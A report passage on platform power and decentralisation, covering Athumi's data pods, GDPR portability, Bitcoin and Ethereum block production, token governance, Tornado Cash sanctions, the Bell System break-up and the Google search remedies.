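Flanders tried to solve the incentive problem with public money. The Flemish Government planned a public data company that would offer secure storage to every citizen who wanted it, and in May 2023 it launched Athumi, with a platform based on Solid. Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* reports that Athumi would supply the technology and people would access their storage through itsme, an identity app that many Belgians already had.

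The first use was job applications. A candidate could let the recruitment company Randstad see a certified copy of their diploma. Randstad had good reason to take part because it could trust the document without checking it separately. Athumi later let students share proof of enrolment in the same way, and Computable, a Belgian technology site, names Manpower and the retailer Colruyt among the employers that worked with it.

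Few figures show how many people use the pods. Athumi's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), its first annual report, lists 5,332 connected businesses and 913,000 data transactions, but these cover all four of its platforms, and the report does not give the number of pod users. One of the other platforms, which helps builders avoid underground cables and pipes, received 283,229 requests that year. Athumi lost €4.3 million in 2023. Companyweb's *Information about DNB* shows a loss of €0.8 million in 2024, on turnover of €38.7 million. Most of that turnover probably did not come from pods, because in January 2024 Athumi took over billing for the cable service and all requests for property information in Flemish home sales began to go through its paid platform.

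According to Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026), the newspaper De Tijd reported in October 2026 that Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros in start-up capital, and that its losses were mounting. This seems to conflict with Athumi's claim that the diploma service was in production in 2023. Both could be true if Athumi built a way to share a few certificates but never the general vault that politicians had promised. Athumi's *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026), a presentation from June, describes the company's speciality as access to "premium data" from consumers, government and businesses, which is much broader than citizens' vaults.

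People in Flanders are willing to install a government app when it does something they need. Digitaal Vlaanderen, the region's digital agency, says its app for dealing with the government passed one million downloads in 2025, partly because it added the vouchers people use to pay for household help. Narayanan and colleagues had advised developers to offer benefits besides privacy, since people rarely choose a product for privacy alone.

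### The standard and Inrupt

Solid's specifications are usable but unfinished. The *Solid26 Implementation Guide* gives developers a fixed set of versions to build against, chosen because they are the most widely implemented. It recommends a May 2024 draft of the main protocol and version 0.1.0 of the login specification, from March 2022. The World Wide Web Consortium set up a working group in 2024 to develop a formal standard in this area. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, took over stewardship of the Solid project the same year, so Solid's future no longer depends entirely on Berners-Lee's company.

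He co-founded that company, Inrupt, in 2018, and it raised $30 million in 2021. It sells Solid software to governments and businesses, and has also worked with the BBC and a British bank. Inrupt (2024) announced a three-year partnership with Athumi in March 2024, so the agreement is due to end in 2027. Losing Athumi, its best-known public customer, would hurt Inrupt, but other companies could still use Solid's open specifications.

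### Data portability under the GDPR

The GDPR provides some of the same benefits by law, without requiring companies to redesign their services. Article 20 gives people the right to receive a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The company normally has one month to respond. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. Regulators interpret "provided" to include records of a person's activity, such as their search history, but not the conclusions a company draws from them.

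In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about half of respondents had heard of the right to move their data between providers, and roughly one in eight said they had used it, though some may have been thinking of switching banks or phone companies. Google said that people made an average of 8.2 million exports a month with its Takeout tool in 2021. That is equivalent to well under 1% of Google's users each month, and many of those people presumably wanted a backup and didn't plan to leave.

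The files are often hard to use. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson made 230 portability requests for a 2019 study and received data in many different formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements. The new provider must also be able to import the file. Even a perfect copy may leave out what matters most. A list of Facebook friends, for example, contains their names but no way to reach them from another social network.

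A one-off download also goes out of date. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required gatekeepers to give users, and companies those users authorise, continuous, real-time access to the users' data. As with Solid, an outside application asks the user's permission and then reads the data where it is stored. But the gatekeeper keeps the data and runs the interface, so it has more control than it would under Solid. The legal duty does give it a reason to take part, which Solid has never given a large platform.

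### Cooperatives

Someone who stores their own data still has no say in an application's fees, rules or rankings. A cooperative deals with this by letting members own the company. It can keep everything on one central server, so in Buterin's terms it can be architecturally centralised and still spread political control. (Some blockchain projects sell or give out tokens for a similar purpose.)

Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative, began selling stock photographs in 2013 and was still trading more than a decade later. Its photographers own shares, vote on important decisions and receive 50% or 75% of each sale, depending on the licence. Stocksy limits how many photographers can join, which helps to keep its collection distinctive. It also faces weaker network effects than a social network does, because a designer can buy one picture from Stocksy and the next from Getty Images, regardless of where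 other designers shop.

TheGoodData was a British cooperative whose members installed a browser extension that collected their browsing records. The cooperative sold these records and put much of the money towards charitable lending. It has since dissolved.

A small data cooperative has little to sell. If a buyer paid $2 a year for each member's records (an invented figure), a cooperative with 10,000 members would earn $20,000, not enough to employ one programmer. Meta earns far more from each American user, but it also sells their attention through an auction with millions of advertisers. Buyers can easily do without the records of 10,000 people, so collective ownership gives the members little bargaining power.

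### Ownership and the network effect

In the earlier example of services A and B, keeping photos in a pod would make almost no difference if the services did not interoperate, because the user's contacts would still be on A. With interoperability, B was better by 20, but switching costs of 25 kept the user on A. If photos accounted for 15 of the 25 and a pod preserved them, switching costs would fall to 10 and the user would gain by moving to B.

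Data portability and interoperability can be enough in combination when neither is enough alone. Pods could in theory provide both, if platform A stored its users' posts in their pods and platform B could read them there. But platform A's owner has little reason to allow this unless the law requires it.

User-held data is more promising where network effects are weak. For example, a student who wants to send a certificate to an employer needs only the university and that employer to take part, whether or not the student's friends have pods.

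## Bitcoin and Ethereum

A student can safely keep their own diploma, because the university's signature shows whether anyone has altered it. Digital money is harder, because Alice's signature proves that she agreed to pay Bob, but not that she hasn't already paid Carol with the same coin. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (Soleimani, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to trust a bank or similar company to keep one ledger. Bitcoin, started in 2009, lets strangers keep the ledger together. Ethereum, launched in 2015, does the same for programs as well as payments. Neither has an operator, but a few companies now choose the contents of most blocks on both, and most people use them through other companies.

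### How strangers agree on a ledger

To pay Bob, Alice signs a transaction and sends it to some of the network's computers, called nodes, which check it and pass it on. Miners gather waiting transactions into a block. Each block includes the hash of the block before it, so altering an old block would break the link to every later one.

Under Bitcoin's proof of work, nodes accept a block only if its hash is below a certain threshold. Nobody can predict which block will qualify, so miners keep changing a number in the block and trying again. A modern mining machine makes more than 100 trillion attempts a second, but any node can check the result with a single calculation. The miner who finds a valid block gets newly created bitcoins, currently 3.125, plus the fees in the block. Roughly every two weeks, the software adjusts the threshold to keep blocks about ten minutes apart.

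If two miners find a block at almost the same time, nodes may briefly disagree about which block comes next, but they then follow whichever chain becomes longer. Proof of work also defeats Sybil attacks, because ten thousand fake miners sharing one machine would find no more blocks than the machine alone.

Suppose Alice buys a car from Bob and then secretly tries to build a longer chain that leaves out the payment. If she has 30% of the computing power and is six blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is 0.6%. With 45% of the computing power, her chance is 30%, and with more than half she will eventually succeed. Even then, she could not spend other people's coins, because she lacks their keys, or award herself extra bitcoins, because nodes would reject the block.

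This protection depends on paying miners indefinitely. Soleimani cites the economist Eric Budish, who argues that miners' regular income must be large compared with what an attacker could gain. The number of new bitcoins miners receive per block halves about every four years. Figures in *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) imply that fees added about 0.027 bitcoins per block in the three months from late July 2025, less than 1% of miners' income. Unless fees or the price of bitcoin rise a lot, attacks will become cheaper.

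### Why miners join pools

Bitcoin miners find about 52,560 blocks a year. A miner with 0.001% of the computing power can expect to find 0.53 of them, and has a 59% chance of finding none while still paying for electricity. A pool with 20% of the computing power finds about 29 blocks a day. A small miner who joins the pool has the same expected income, minus the pool's fee, but receives it more steadily.

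The pool sends its members a block template, with the transactions already chosen and the reward payable to the pool. Members report any hash that meets a much easier threshold. The pool uses these reports to measure how much work each member has done and divides its income accordingly. A member who finds a winning block cannot steal the reward, because changing the payment address would change the hash.

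Large pools may also earn slightly more per machine. When two blocks compete, the losing miner gets nothing, and a large pool is more likely to extend its own block first. Sakurai and Shudo (2025), in *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks*, calculate the effect for a network where every block takes the same time to reach other miners. The gain or loss per unit of computing power is approximately:

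2 × (*d*/*T*) × (*a* − *H*)

Here *d* is the delay, *T* is the ten minutes between blocks, *a* is the miner's share, and *H* is the HHI on a scale of 0 to 1. A miner therefore needs a share larger than *H* to gain. With a delay of one second, a pool with 30% earns only 0.1% more per unit of computing power than a tiny miner, which is less than many pools charge in fees. The calculation leaves out electricity prices and hardware, which probably have much more influence on who mines. Steady income seems to explain the existence of pools better than this small advantage does.

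### What a pool operator can do

The two largest pools, Foundry and AntPool, mined about 43% of blocks in November 2025. In Kumar's data, which covers June 2024 to November 2026, AntPool mined 24,153 of 124,395 blocks, or 19%. Eight smaller pools use block templates that closely resemble AntPool's, and including them raises the share to 31%. Foundry is the largest pool, so it must have mined at least as many blocks as AntPool alone, which means Foundry and the AntPool group together mined more than half.

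If one operator runs the whole group, Bitcoin's Nakamoto coefficient for block production over that period was 2. Similar templates don't prove that the pools share an operator, since they may use the same software. Braiins Pool, one of the eight, adopted new rules in mid-2026 that most of the others had still not adopted.

A pool operator chooses which transactions go into the pool's blocks, and could withhold members' pay. An operator with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power could also try to reverse payments. But miners own their machines and can switch them to another pool within minutes. Many did so in 2014, when the pool GHash.io briefly reached about half of the total. GHash.io promised to stay below 40%.

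Ordinary nodes have less influence over the contents of blocks than one might expect from their number. Kumar compared the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software, who set its defaults; the people who run nodes, who decide which transactions to pass on; and mining pools, which decide which transactions to mine. Pools with half the computing power began accepting transactions with very low fees 43 days before Bitcoin Core released a version that did so by default. The pools only had to change a setting, and doing so brought in some money.

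Pools were much slower to accept four rules that protect users of Lightning, a network for quick payments built on Bitcoin. These rules required new software and earned pools almost nothing, so it took between 8 and 20 months after release for pools with half the computing power to adopt them. Seven of the pools that resemble AntPool never adopted them.

The third case was a dispute over whether people should store larger pieces of data in Bitcoin transactions. When pools with half the computing power accepted such transactions, 69% of reachable nodes still did not pass them on by default. The transactions still got through, because they needed only a few nodes to pass them on or a direct route to a pool. Running a node lets people check the ledger for themselves, but it does little to keep out valid transactions they dislike.

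Engineers have designed systems that let a pool's members choose the transactions while the pool still evens out their income. These systems would remove much of the operator's power without ending pools. One of them, Stratum V2, produced its first known block on the main network in June 2026, but too few miners use such systems yet for Kumar to measure them separately.

### Staking on Ethereum

Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake in September 2022, which cut its electricity use by more than 99%. To take part, a validator locks up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block, and others vote on it. Validators with more stake get more turns, and those who sign conflicting blocks lose some of their stake. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it, so a group with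 more than a third could stop blocks from becoming final.

Many people don't have 32 ether or don't want to run a validator. The largest alternative, Lido, accepts any amount, stakes it through professional operators, and gives depositors a token they can sell or lend. The token is more useful when more exchanges and lenders accept it, which helps the largest service. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lido controlled about 30% of all staked ether in 2023. Dozens of operators ran the machines, so Lido did not control them directly, but holders of its separate governance token had a say in which operators it used.

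### The profit from ordering transactions

Whoever arranges a block can profit by choosing the order of its transactions. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of the subject, traces the first warning about this to a Reddit post in August 2014, about a year before Ethereum launched.

Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 ether and $2 million, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Bob offers $100,000 and expects 47.6 ether. An attacker who sees his pending order buys $100,000 of ether before it goes through, which raises the price, so Bob gets only 43.3. The attacker immediately sells for about $109,500 and makes $9,500 before fees. Bob could have limited his loss by setting a minimum amount of ether to accept. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) found more than one of these "sandwich"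 attacks for every two blocks.

Finding such trades takes fast software and constant effort. If every validator had to do it alone, large staking companies would earn more than people staking at home, who would then have a reason to hand their ether to those companies. In 2021 Buterin proposed letting validators auction off the job, which is called proposer-builder separation.

Traders called searchers find profitable sequences of transactions and send them to builders. Each builder assembles a block and bids to have it used. An intermediary called a relay checks the block but shows the proposer only a short summary and the bid, because proposers who saw the contents first could copy the profitable trades and keep the money. The proposer signs the best offer, and the relay then releases the block. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports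 that this system accounted for over 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks in December 2025.

### How two builders came to dominate

The auction gives small validators much the same price for a block as large ones, but it has concentrated the building. Mizrach and Yoshida compare three groups that produced or approved Ethereum's blocks:

| Group | Period | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Mining pools | August–September 2022 | 1,245 |
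| Validators (ten largest) | September–October 2022 | 1,009 |
| Builders | January 2024–April 2025 | 3,186 |

By their count, the builder Beaverbuild produced about 44% of blocks and Titan about 34%. The top three builders together produced 85.9%. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The main reason seems to be exclusive order flow, meaning transactions that only one or a few builders receive. Suppose the public transactions are worth 1 ether to any builder, and one builder also gets private transactions worth 0.2. Competitors cannot bid more than 1 without losing money. The favoured builder can bid 1.001, win every time and keep 0.199. Searchers then prefer to send their transactions to the builder that usually wins.

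*From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulating ten builders, with settings based on data from July to September 2024. When all ten had similar speed and access to private transactions, they won about equally often and passed much of their blocks' value to proposers. A moderate speed advantage reduced proposers' income but did not concentrate the market. Better access to private transactions did concentrate it, and allowed the favoured builders to win while bidding a smaller share of their blocks' value.

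Zhang and colleagues looked for exclusive flows in two years of real transactions ending in August 2025. A builder with half the market will receive many of everyone's transactions anyway, so they compared how each flow's payments were split among builders with the builders' overall market shares. Only 75 of 164,249 flows were clearly exclusive, but these provided 71% of builders' trading revenue.

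They also found that Titan's and Beaverbuild's shares had stopped following their exclusive revenue by late 2024, and that some small builders with exclusive flows did not grow. They conclude that the auction's design inevitably centralises building, because second place earns nothing and success attracts more order flow. The mechanism is convincing, but "inevitably" is too strong, because their evidence on timing consists of correlations in a single market and a different auction might divide the business differently.

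Builders cannot forge payments, and a proposer can still assemble a block without a builder. The harm to ordinary users is mostly worse prices and worse positions in the block. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that people would have to pay about $7.2 million a month, or $0.21 more per transaction, to guarantee places in the first quarter of each block.

### Proposed remedies

Beaverbuild, Flashbots and Nethermind launched BuilderNet to let builders share order flow inside secure hardware that hides it from the operators. By January 2026 it produced 25.5% of blocks. Zhang and colleagues are sceptical because BuilderNet's order flow was almost identical to Beaverbuild's and its members do not bid against one another. BuilderNet may spread control among its members without making the market more competitive.

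*Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, would write the separation of proposers and builders into the protocol. They would no longer have to trust a relay to complete the exchange. The upgrade is due on a public test network on 15 December 2026, but developers have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The upgrade would do more to limit the relays' power than the builders', since a builder with better private transactions could still outbid the others.

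Other proposals target the profit from ordering transactions or the power to exclude people. The protocol could destroy some of this income or share it among all validators. Mizrach and Yoshida suggest ordering transactions by fee, or hiding them in private pools until they are in a block. Inclusion lists would let several validators require a builder to include particular transactions, so a dominant builder could still profit but would find it harder to censor.

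### Do poolable resources always concentrate?

Maleki and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than auctions or pools. They ask how much it costs to have as much influence as *s* participants for *T* periods. With stake, a buyer purchases *s* deposits once and can use them for a month or ten years. If influence instead required human attention, the buyer would have to pay *s* people in every period, so the cost would grow with *s* × *T*.

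They prove that the cost grows more slowly than *s* × *T* for any resource that people can divide, reuse and transfer, and whose influence depends only on the total amount. No change to a blockchain's rules can alter this if the resource keeps all four properties. Mining hardware and stake both have them.

The proof shows that lasting concentration can be cheap, not that it always happens. A small holder's stake also lasts for years. The theorem doesn't apply to electricity, because miners have to keep buying it, yet Bitcoin's pools are concentrated anyway. The miner with a 59% chance of earning nothing in a year would still have a reason to join a pool if machines wore out every month.

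The alternatives also have problems. People can rent out verified identities or pay others to do tasks for them. A system could give each account votes equal to the square root of its coins, so that 100 coins bring only 10 votes. But someone who splits those coins among 100 accounts gets 100 votes, so the system would still need to know who owns each account.

### The verdict depends on what is counted

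Ethereum looks much less concentrated when measured by validators than by builders, although both help produce the same blocks. In *SoK*, a review of earlier measurements, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) show that smaller decisions also affect the result, such as whether to treat a pool as one entity or as thousands of miners, and how long to count blocks. A pool with 1% of Bitcoin's computing power has a 24% chance of finding no blocks in a day, so a daily count would often miss it.

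Measures of how concentrated a token's ownership is can vary widely with the method used. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) examined UNI, the voting token of the exchange Uniswap, varying which holders and types of address to count, what period to use, and whether to merge addresses with the same owner. The concentration index (HHI) ranged from 109, which is very dispersed, to 2,336, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. For the token LINK, it ranged from 115 to 562.

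The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, hardly changed. It was about 0.99 or higher for both tokens because a small fraction of addresses held nearly everything. The two measures can disagree because a few hundred rich holders among hundreds of thousands make ownership very unequal, even if no single holder owns much of the total. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting a range and stating the choices behind it. They did not study block production, so their result doesn't undermine the builder figures, in which Beaverbuild and Titan dominate by any reasonable count.

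### Voting with tokens

Uniswap's users can trade without a company's permission, but holders of its UNI token vote on changes to the protocol and on its treasury. Liu and colleagues found that two addresses together have enough votes to reach a quorum, the minimum for a valid decision. Other holders can still outvote them if enough of them vote. In early 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz voted 15 million UNI against a plan to extend Uniswap to another blockchain, but the plan passed.

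Tying votes to tokens stops people from winning with fake accounts, but it also lets them buy control. In April 2022, someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to win a vote at the lending project Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of the project's funds to themselves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A delay between acquiring tokens and voting would have prevented this attack, but it would not stop a rich buyer from acquiring control more slowly.

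Steem, a blockchain-based social network, had a similar problem with exchanges, which hold tokens for their customers. Its token holders elected the people who produced blocks. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, along with a large stake in its tokens, which the existing producers froze. Three exchanges, including Binance, then used their customers' tokens to help elect producers who supported Sun. Many users left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that kept their posts and balances but excluded Sun's stake.

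Hive is a rare case of a whole community leaving a social network and taking its posts and connections with it. But the move worked because a large group organised it together, and one dissatisfied user could not have done much with a private copy of Steem.

### Exchanges and access providers

People often keep their coins at an exchange because it can reset a forgotten password and makes it easy to convert coins into ordinary money. They then depend on the exchange much as they would on a bank, sometimes with less protection. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept working, but that did not help people whose coins FTX had held.

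People who hold their own keys usually still need a company to reach the blockchain. A phone or browser cannot easily store and check a whole blockchain, so apps get the data from someone else's server. After building two small Ethereum applications, Moxie Marlinspike reported in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) that nearly all apps relied on one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, and used the data without checking it. The companies could also see which accounts people looked up.

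Marlinspike then created a non-fungible token (NFT), which records ownership of something such as a picture. Many NFTs contain only a web address for the picture, and whoever runs that site can change it. Marlinspike's looked like artwork on the marketplace OpenSea but appeared as a pile-of-poo emoji in the buyer's wallet. OpenSea removed it after a few days. The token was still on the blockchain, but it also disappeared from Marlinspike's own wallet because the wallet app got its list of NFTs from OpenSea.

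Marlinspike gave the same explanation he had given for messaging, that people don't want to run servers and that platforms improve faster than protocols. He thought engineers should accept this and use cryptography to reduce how much people have to trust the servers. Buterin broadly accepted the description but expected better tools. A "light client", for example, can check a server's answers against a small amount of blockchain data. This stops a provider from lying about a balance, but not from refusing to answer. In November 2020, a fault at Infura led Binance and others to suspend ether withdrawals for a few hours.

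### The case for user-owned networks

Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thinks blockchains can combine the fairness of protocols with the funding of platforms. In *Why Decentralization Matters* (2018) and the book *Read Write Own* (2024), he argues that platforms first attract users and developers, then extract money from them once they have few alternatives. Twitter's treatment of outside developers fits this pattern. Email and the web avoided it because nobody owned them, but RSS lost to companies that could pay for development and subsidise growth.

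In Dixon's account, a blockchain network can fix its fees and access rules in code, so that the founding company cannot later change them alone. It can also give tokens to early users and developers, who benefit if the network grows.

The earlier example of services A and B shows why this could work. Staying on A was worth 59 more to a user than moving alone to B, so B has to offer the first person to move tokens worth just over 59. Each move makes B more attractive and A less so, which reduces the next payment by 2. After 30 people have moved, at a total cost of about 900, the others gain by moving even without payment.

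In practice, people can collect the tokens and leave, or open hundreds of accounts to claim more. The tokens also have to be worth something before the network is useful, so early buyers are mostly speculating. Dixon acknowledges the speculation but thinks it distracts from the technology's more productive uses.

Users can also own less of a network than "ownership by users" suggests. When Uniswap created UNI in 2020, it gave 400 tokens to every address that had used the exchange, but set aside about 40% of the total for its team, investors and advisers. Dixon's firm is one of those investors and profits when such networks succeed. His argument is stronger for the fixed rules, which protect small users even if they own no tokens, than for voting, where users with little money have little say.

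### Operating under legal pressure

In May 2021, when China hosted nearly half of Bitcoin mining, its government began to shut the industry down. Bitcoin's computing power fell by about half within two months. The network kept adding blocks to the ledger, but more slowly until the software lowered the difficulty of mining them. By the end of the year, miners elsewhere, some using machines moved from China, had replaced the lost capacity.

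The United States tested Ethereum more directly in August 2022, when the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of Ethereum programs that hide where payments come from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, and later withdraws it to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the user made one of the deposits but does not reveal which one. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

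Companies quickly cut off Tornado Cash. The software site GitHub removed its code, Infura and Alchemy blocked requests to it, and Circle froze the sanctioned addresses' holdings of its dollar-linked token, USDC. In 2020, the developers had given up their ability to change the core programs, so these kept running. People with enough technical skill could still reach them, but use fell sharply.

Several relays also began to leave out sanctioned transactions. In November 2022 these relays handled up to 79% of new blocks on some days. At that rate, if each proposer chose independently, a Tornado Cash transaction would still have entered the ledger after about five blocks on average, or one minute. By February 2023 their share had fallen below half, as more validators used other relays. A determined majority of validators could have censored these transactions much more effectively by refusing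 to build on any block that contained one, but they did not.

In May 2023 an attacker used a deceptive proposal to take over Tornado Cash's token voting and seized tokens held by its governance system. The attacker could not take deposits in the core programs, because no vote could change those programs. Fixed code therefore protected depositors better than user governance did.

A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning programs that could not be changed, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, and a US jury convicted another, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

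Tornado Cash's core programs could not block any user, so they served both people who wanted to donate privately and thieves from North Korea. A bank can refuse a customer it believes is laundering money, but it may also refuse one who has done nothing wrong.

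## Antitrust and competition in the Bell System, Google and Meta cases

The developers of Tornado Cash tried to limit power by writing programs that nobody could change. Many lawyers and economists favour other approaches. Some think a dominant company loses its dominance only when the law makes it deal with its rivals, while others think this happens when somebody builds a better product. American cases about telephones, search and social media provide evidence on both claims.

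### How the law opened the telephone network

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies soon entered the market. By 1907 they had nearly half of America's telephones. The Bell companies mostly refused to connect with independents that competed with them, so many towns had two separate networks, and a shop that wanted to take calls from customers on both had to rent two telephones. The competition still lowered prices, and Bell's revenue per telephone roughly halved between 1895 and 1907.

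AT&T, which owned the Bell companies, bought many of the independent telephone companies. In 1913, under pressure from the Justice Department, it promised to stop buying direct competitors and to let the remaining independents use its long-distance lines. Congress made telephone mergers easier again in 1921, and the Bell System eventually had about 80% of the telephones and carried nearly all long-distance calls in the country.

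dpk.land's *Failure modes for decentralized systems* gives the Bell System as the best historical example of a network that is decentralised in principle but dominated by one operator. The essay is wrong that telephone networks interoperated almost from the start, as the shops with two telephones show. But it is right that interconnection did not free the independents, because Bell controlled most of the lines and so largely decided what anyone could use the network for.

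AT&T also banned customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, sold a cradle called the Carterfone that held a telephone handset against a two-way radio, so that people on ranches and oil fields could take calls. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network. AT&T then made customers rent a protective unit for many devices, until the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards and a standard plug in the late 1970s. The FCC's rules had in effect given the telephone network an open interface, so companies could sell answering machines, fax machines or modems without AT&T's permission.

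Long-distance competition needed a bigger change because MCI, a newer carrier, could reach most customers only through Bell's local lines, and AT&T had good reason to make that difficult. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984, and they became seven regional companies. These did not sell long-distance calls between regions, so they had little reason to favour AT&T over MCI. They also had to give both carriers the same quality of connection.

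Regulators also had to decide how to assign customers who did not choose a long-distance carrier. At first, most of them stayed with AT&T. In 1985 the FCC ordered local companies to divide them among the carriers in proportion to other customers' choices, so that AT&T no longer benefited from their failure to choose.

AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 48% in 1996, when MCI had about 20% and Sprint about 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, therefore fell from over 8,000 to roughly 2,800. The price of long-distance calls fell by more than half over a similar period, partly because of competition and partly because regulators had moved some of the cost of local lines from long-distance calls to a monthly charge on every bill. As a result of that charge, people who made few long-distance calls could pay more overall.

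Customers who changed their local telephone company usually lost their number until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required companies to let them keep it. Mobile companies had to do the same from November 2003. The number itself used to indicate which company should receive the call, but now the caller's network looks this up in a shared database. A single contractor runs the database, much as Bluesky runs the directory for its protocol, but a telephone company may not refuse to release a departing customer's number.

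The economist Minjung Park compared American mobile prices before and after the introduction of number portability. Prices fell by about 1% for the smallest plans and nearly 7% for the largest, so the change probably helped heavy users most.

The break-up did not last. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought two of the others and then AT&T in 2005, took AT&T's name, and bought another regional company the following year. Two more had merged into what became Verizon, which bought MCI. T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three national mobile networks. The rules on interconnection and portability have outlasted the separate companies, and customers still have more choice than in 1983. They can keep their number when they switch provider and attach their own equipment.

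### Google's payments for defaults

A leading treatise on American antitrust law uses AT&T and Microsoft to argue that courts may need aggressive measures to open a market with network effects. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with results. He applied the treatise's argument to search in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

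The Google case was mainly about defaults. By 2021 Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion a year, almost four times its other search costs combined, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple's first licence for Google's search engine did not require exclusivity. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default in Safari. Apple later asked to keep the payments while choosing other defaults, but Google refused. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put its search box on the home screen and install Chrome.

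Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. With Bing at 6%, the HHI was about 8,100. Mehta also found that Google had raised advertising prices in steps of 5–15% so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in its auctions. These increases are a clear example of the rent in Nottingham's definition of centralisation.

Mehta thought the contracts strengthened data feedback in search, and that the extra advertising revenue then paid for more default placements. One of Google's main ranking systems used 13 months of people's searches and clicks, which would take Bing 17.5 years to collect. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A rival that has never received a phrase has no clicks to learn from, and rare phrases make up about a third of Google's searches.

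Allcott and his colleagues found only weak support for data feedback in their search study, but the two findings are compatible because data can improve the answers to rare searches without making people who never think about their search engine switch to another.

### The remedies of September 2025

The Justice Department and a group of states asked for much more than Mehta ordered:

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
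|---|---|---|
| End exclusive deals | Yes, with a one-year limit on conditions for default payments | The deals had shut out rivals |
| Ban payments for defaults | No | Some of Google's partners could suffer badly |
| Share search data with rivals | Yes, but less than requested | The deals had deprived rivals of data |
| Supply rivals with results and ads | Yes, mostly on ordinary commercial terms | Rivals need time to build their own systems |
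| Show users a choice of search engines | No | Little evidence that this increases competition |
| Sell Chrome | No | Too weak a link to the illegal conduct |
| Sell Android if competition did not improve | No | No evidence that a sale was feasible |

The order lasts six years. It also covers Google's AI assistant, because Mehta did not want Google to use the same kind of contract to dominate chatbots.

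American courts require strong evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before they break up a company. Mehta found that Google's better results, investment and brand had also played an important part in its monopoly. The Chrome default accounts for 20% of American searches, but Google had not broken the law by owning Chrome. Over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market in the case. Chrome also depends on Google's systems for logins, storage and security, so Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The plaintiffs' own economist estimated that a sale would shift only about 7% of the market to rivals.

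AT&T was a better candidate for a break-up than Google because its local companies controlled the lines that MCI needed and already served separate areas. The case for making Google sell Chrome was much weaker, but a ban on default payments would have directly addressed the conduct at issue.

Suppose being the default search engine brings a billion searches a year, and Google earns 5 cents on each while a rival earns 3 cents. The rival can pay up to $30 million a year for the default without losing money. Google can pay $40 million and keep $10 million, so it can win the default without an exclusive contract. Ethereum's best-connected block builders can similarly outbid the rest.

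Mehta accepted that phone and browser makers would probably stay with Google because it could pay them more, but he worried that banning these payments would hurt those companies and their customers. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its income from Google, and losing it could leave people with fewer browsers to choose from. Mehta said he might reconsider a ban later. The US Department of Justice argues on appeal that he should first have decided whether competition could recover without a ban.

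AT&T's history offers some evidence that sharing is not enough. A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents for free. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that this increased innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still exclude competitors. Google's rivals may likewise receive useful data but struggle to reach users.

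### Where the Google case stands

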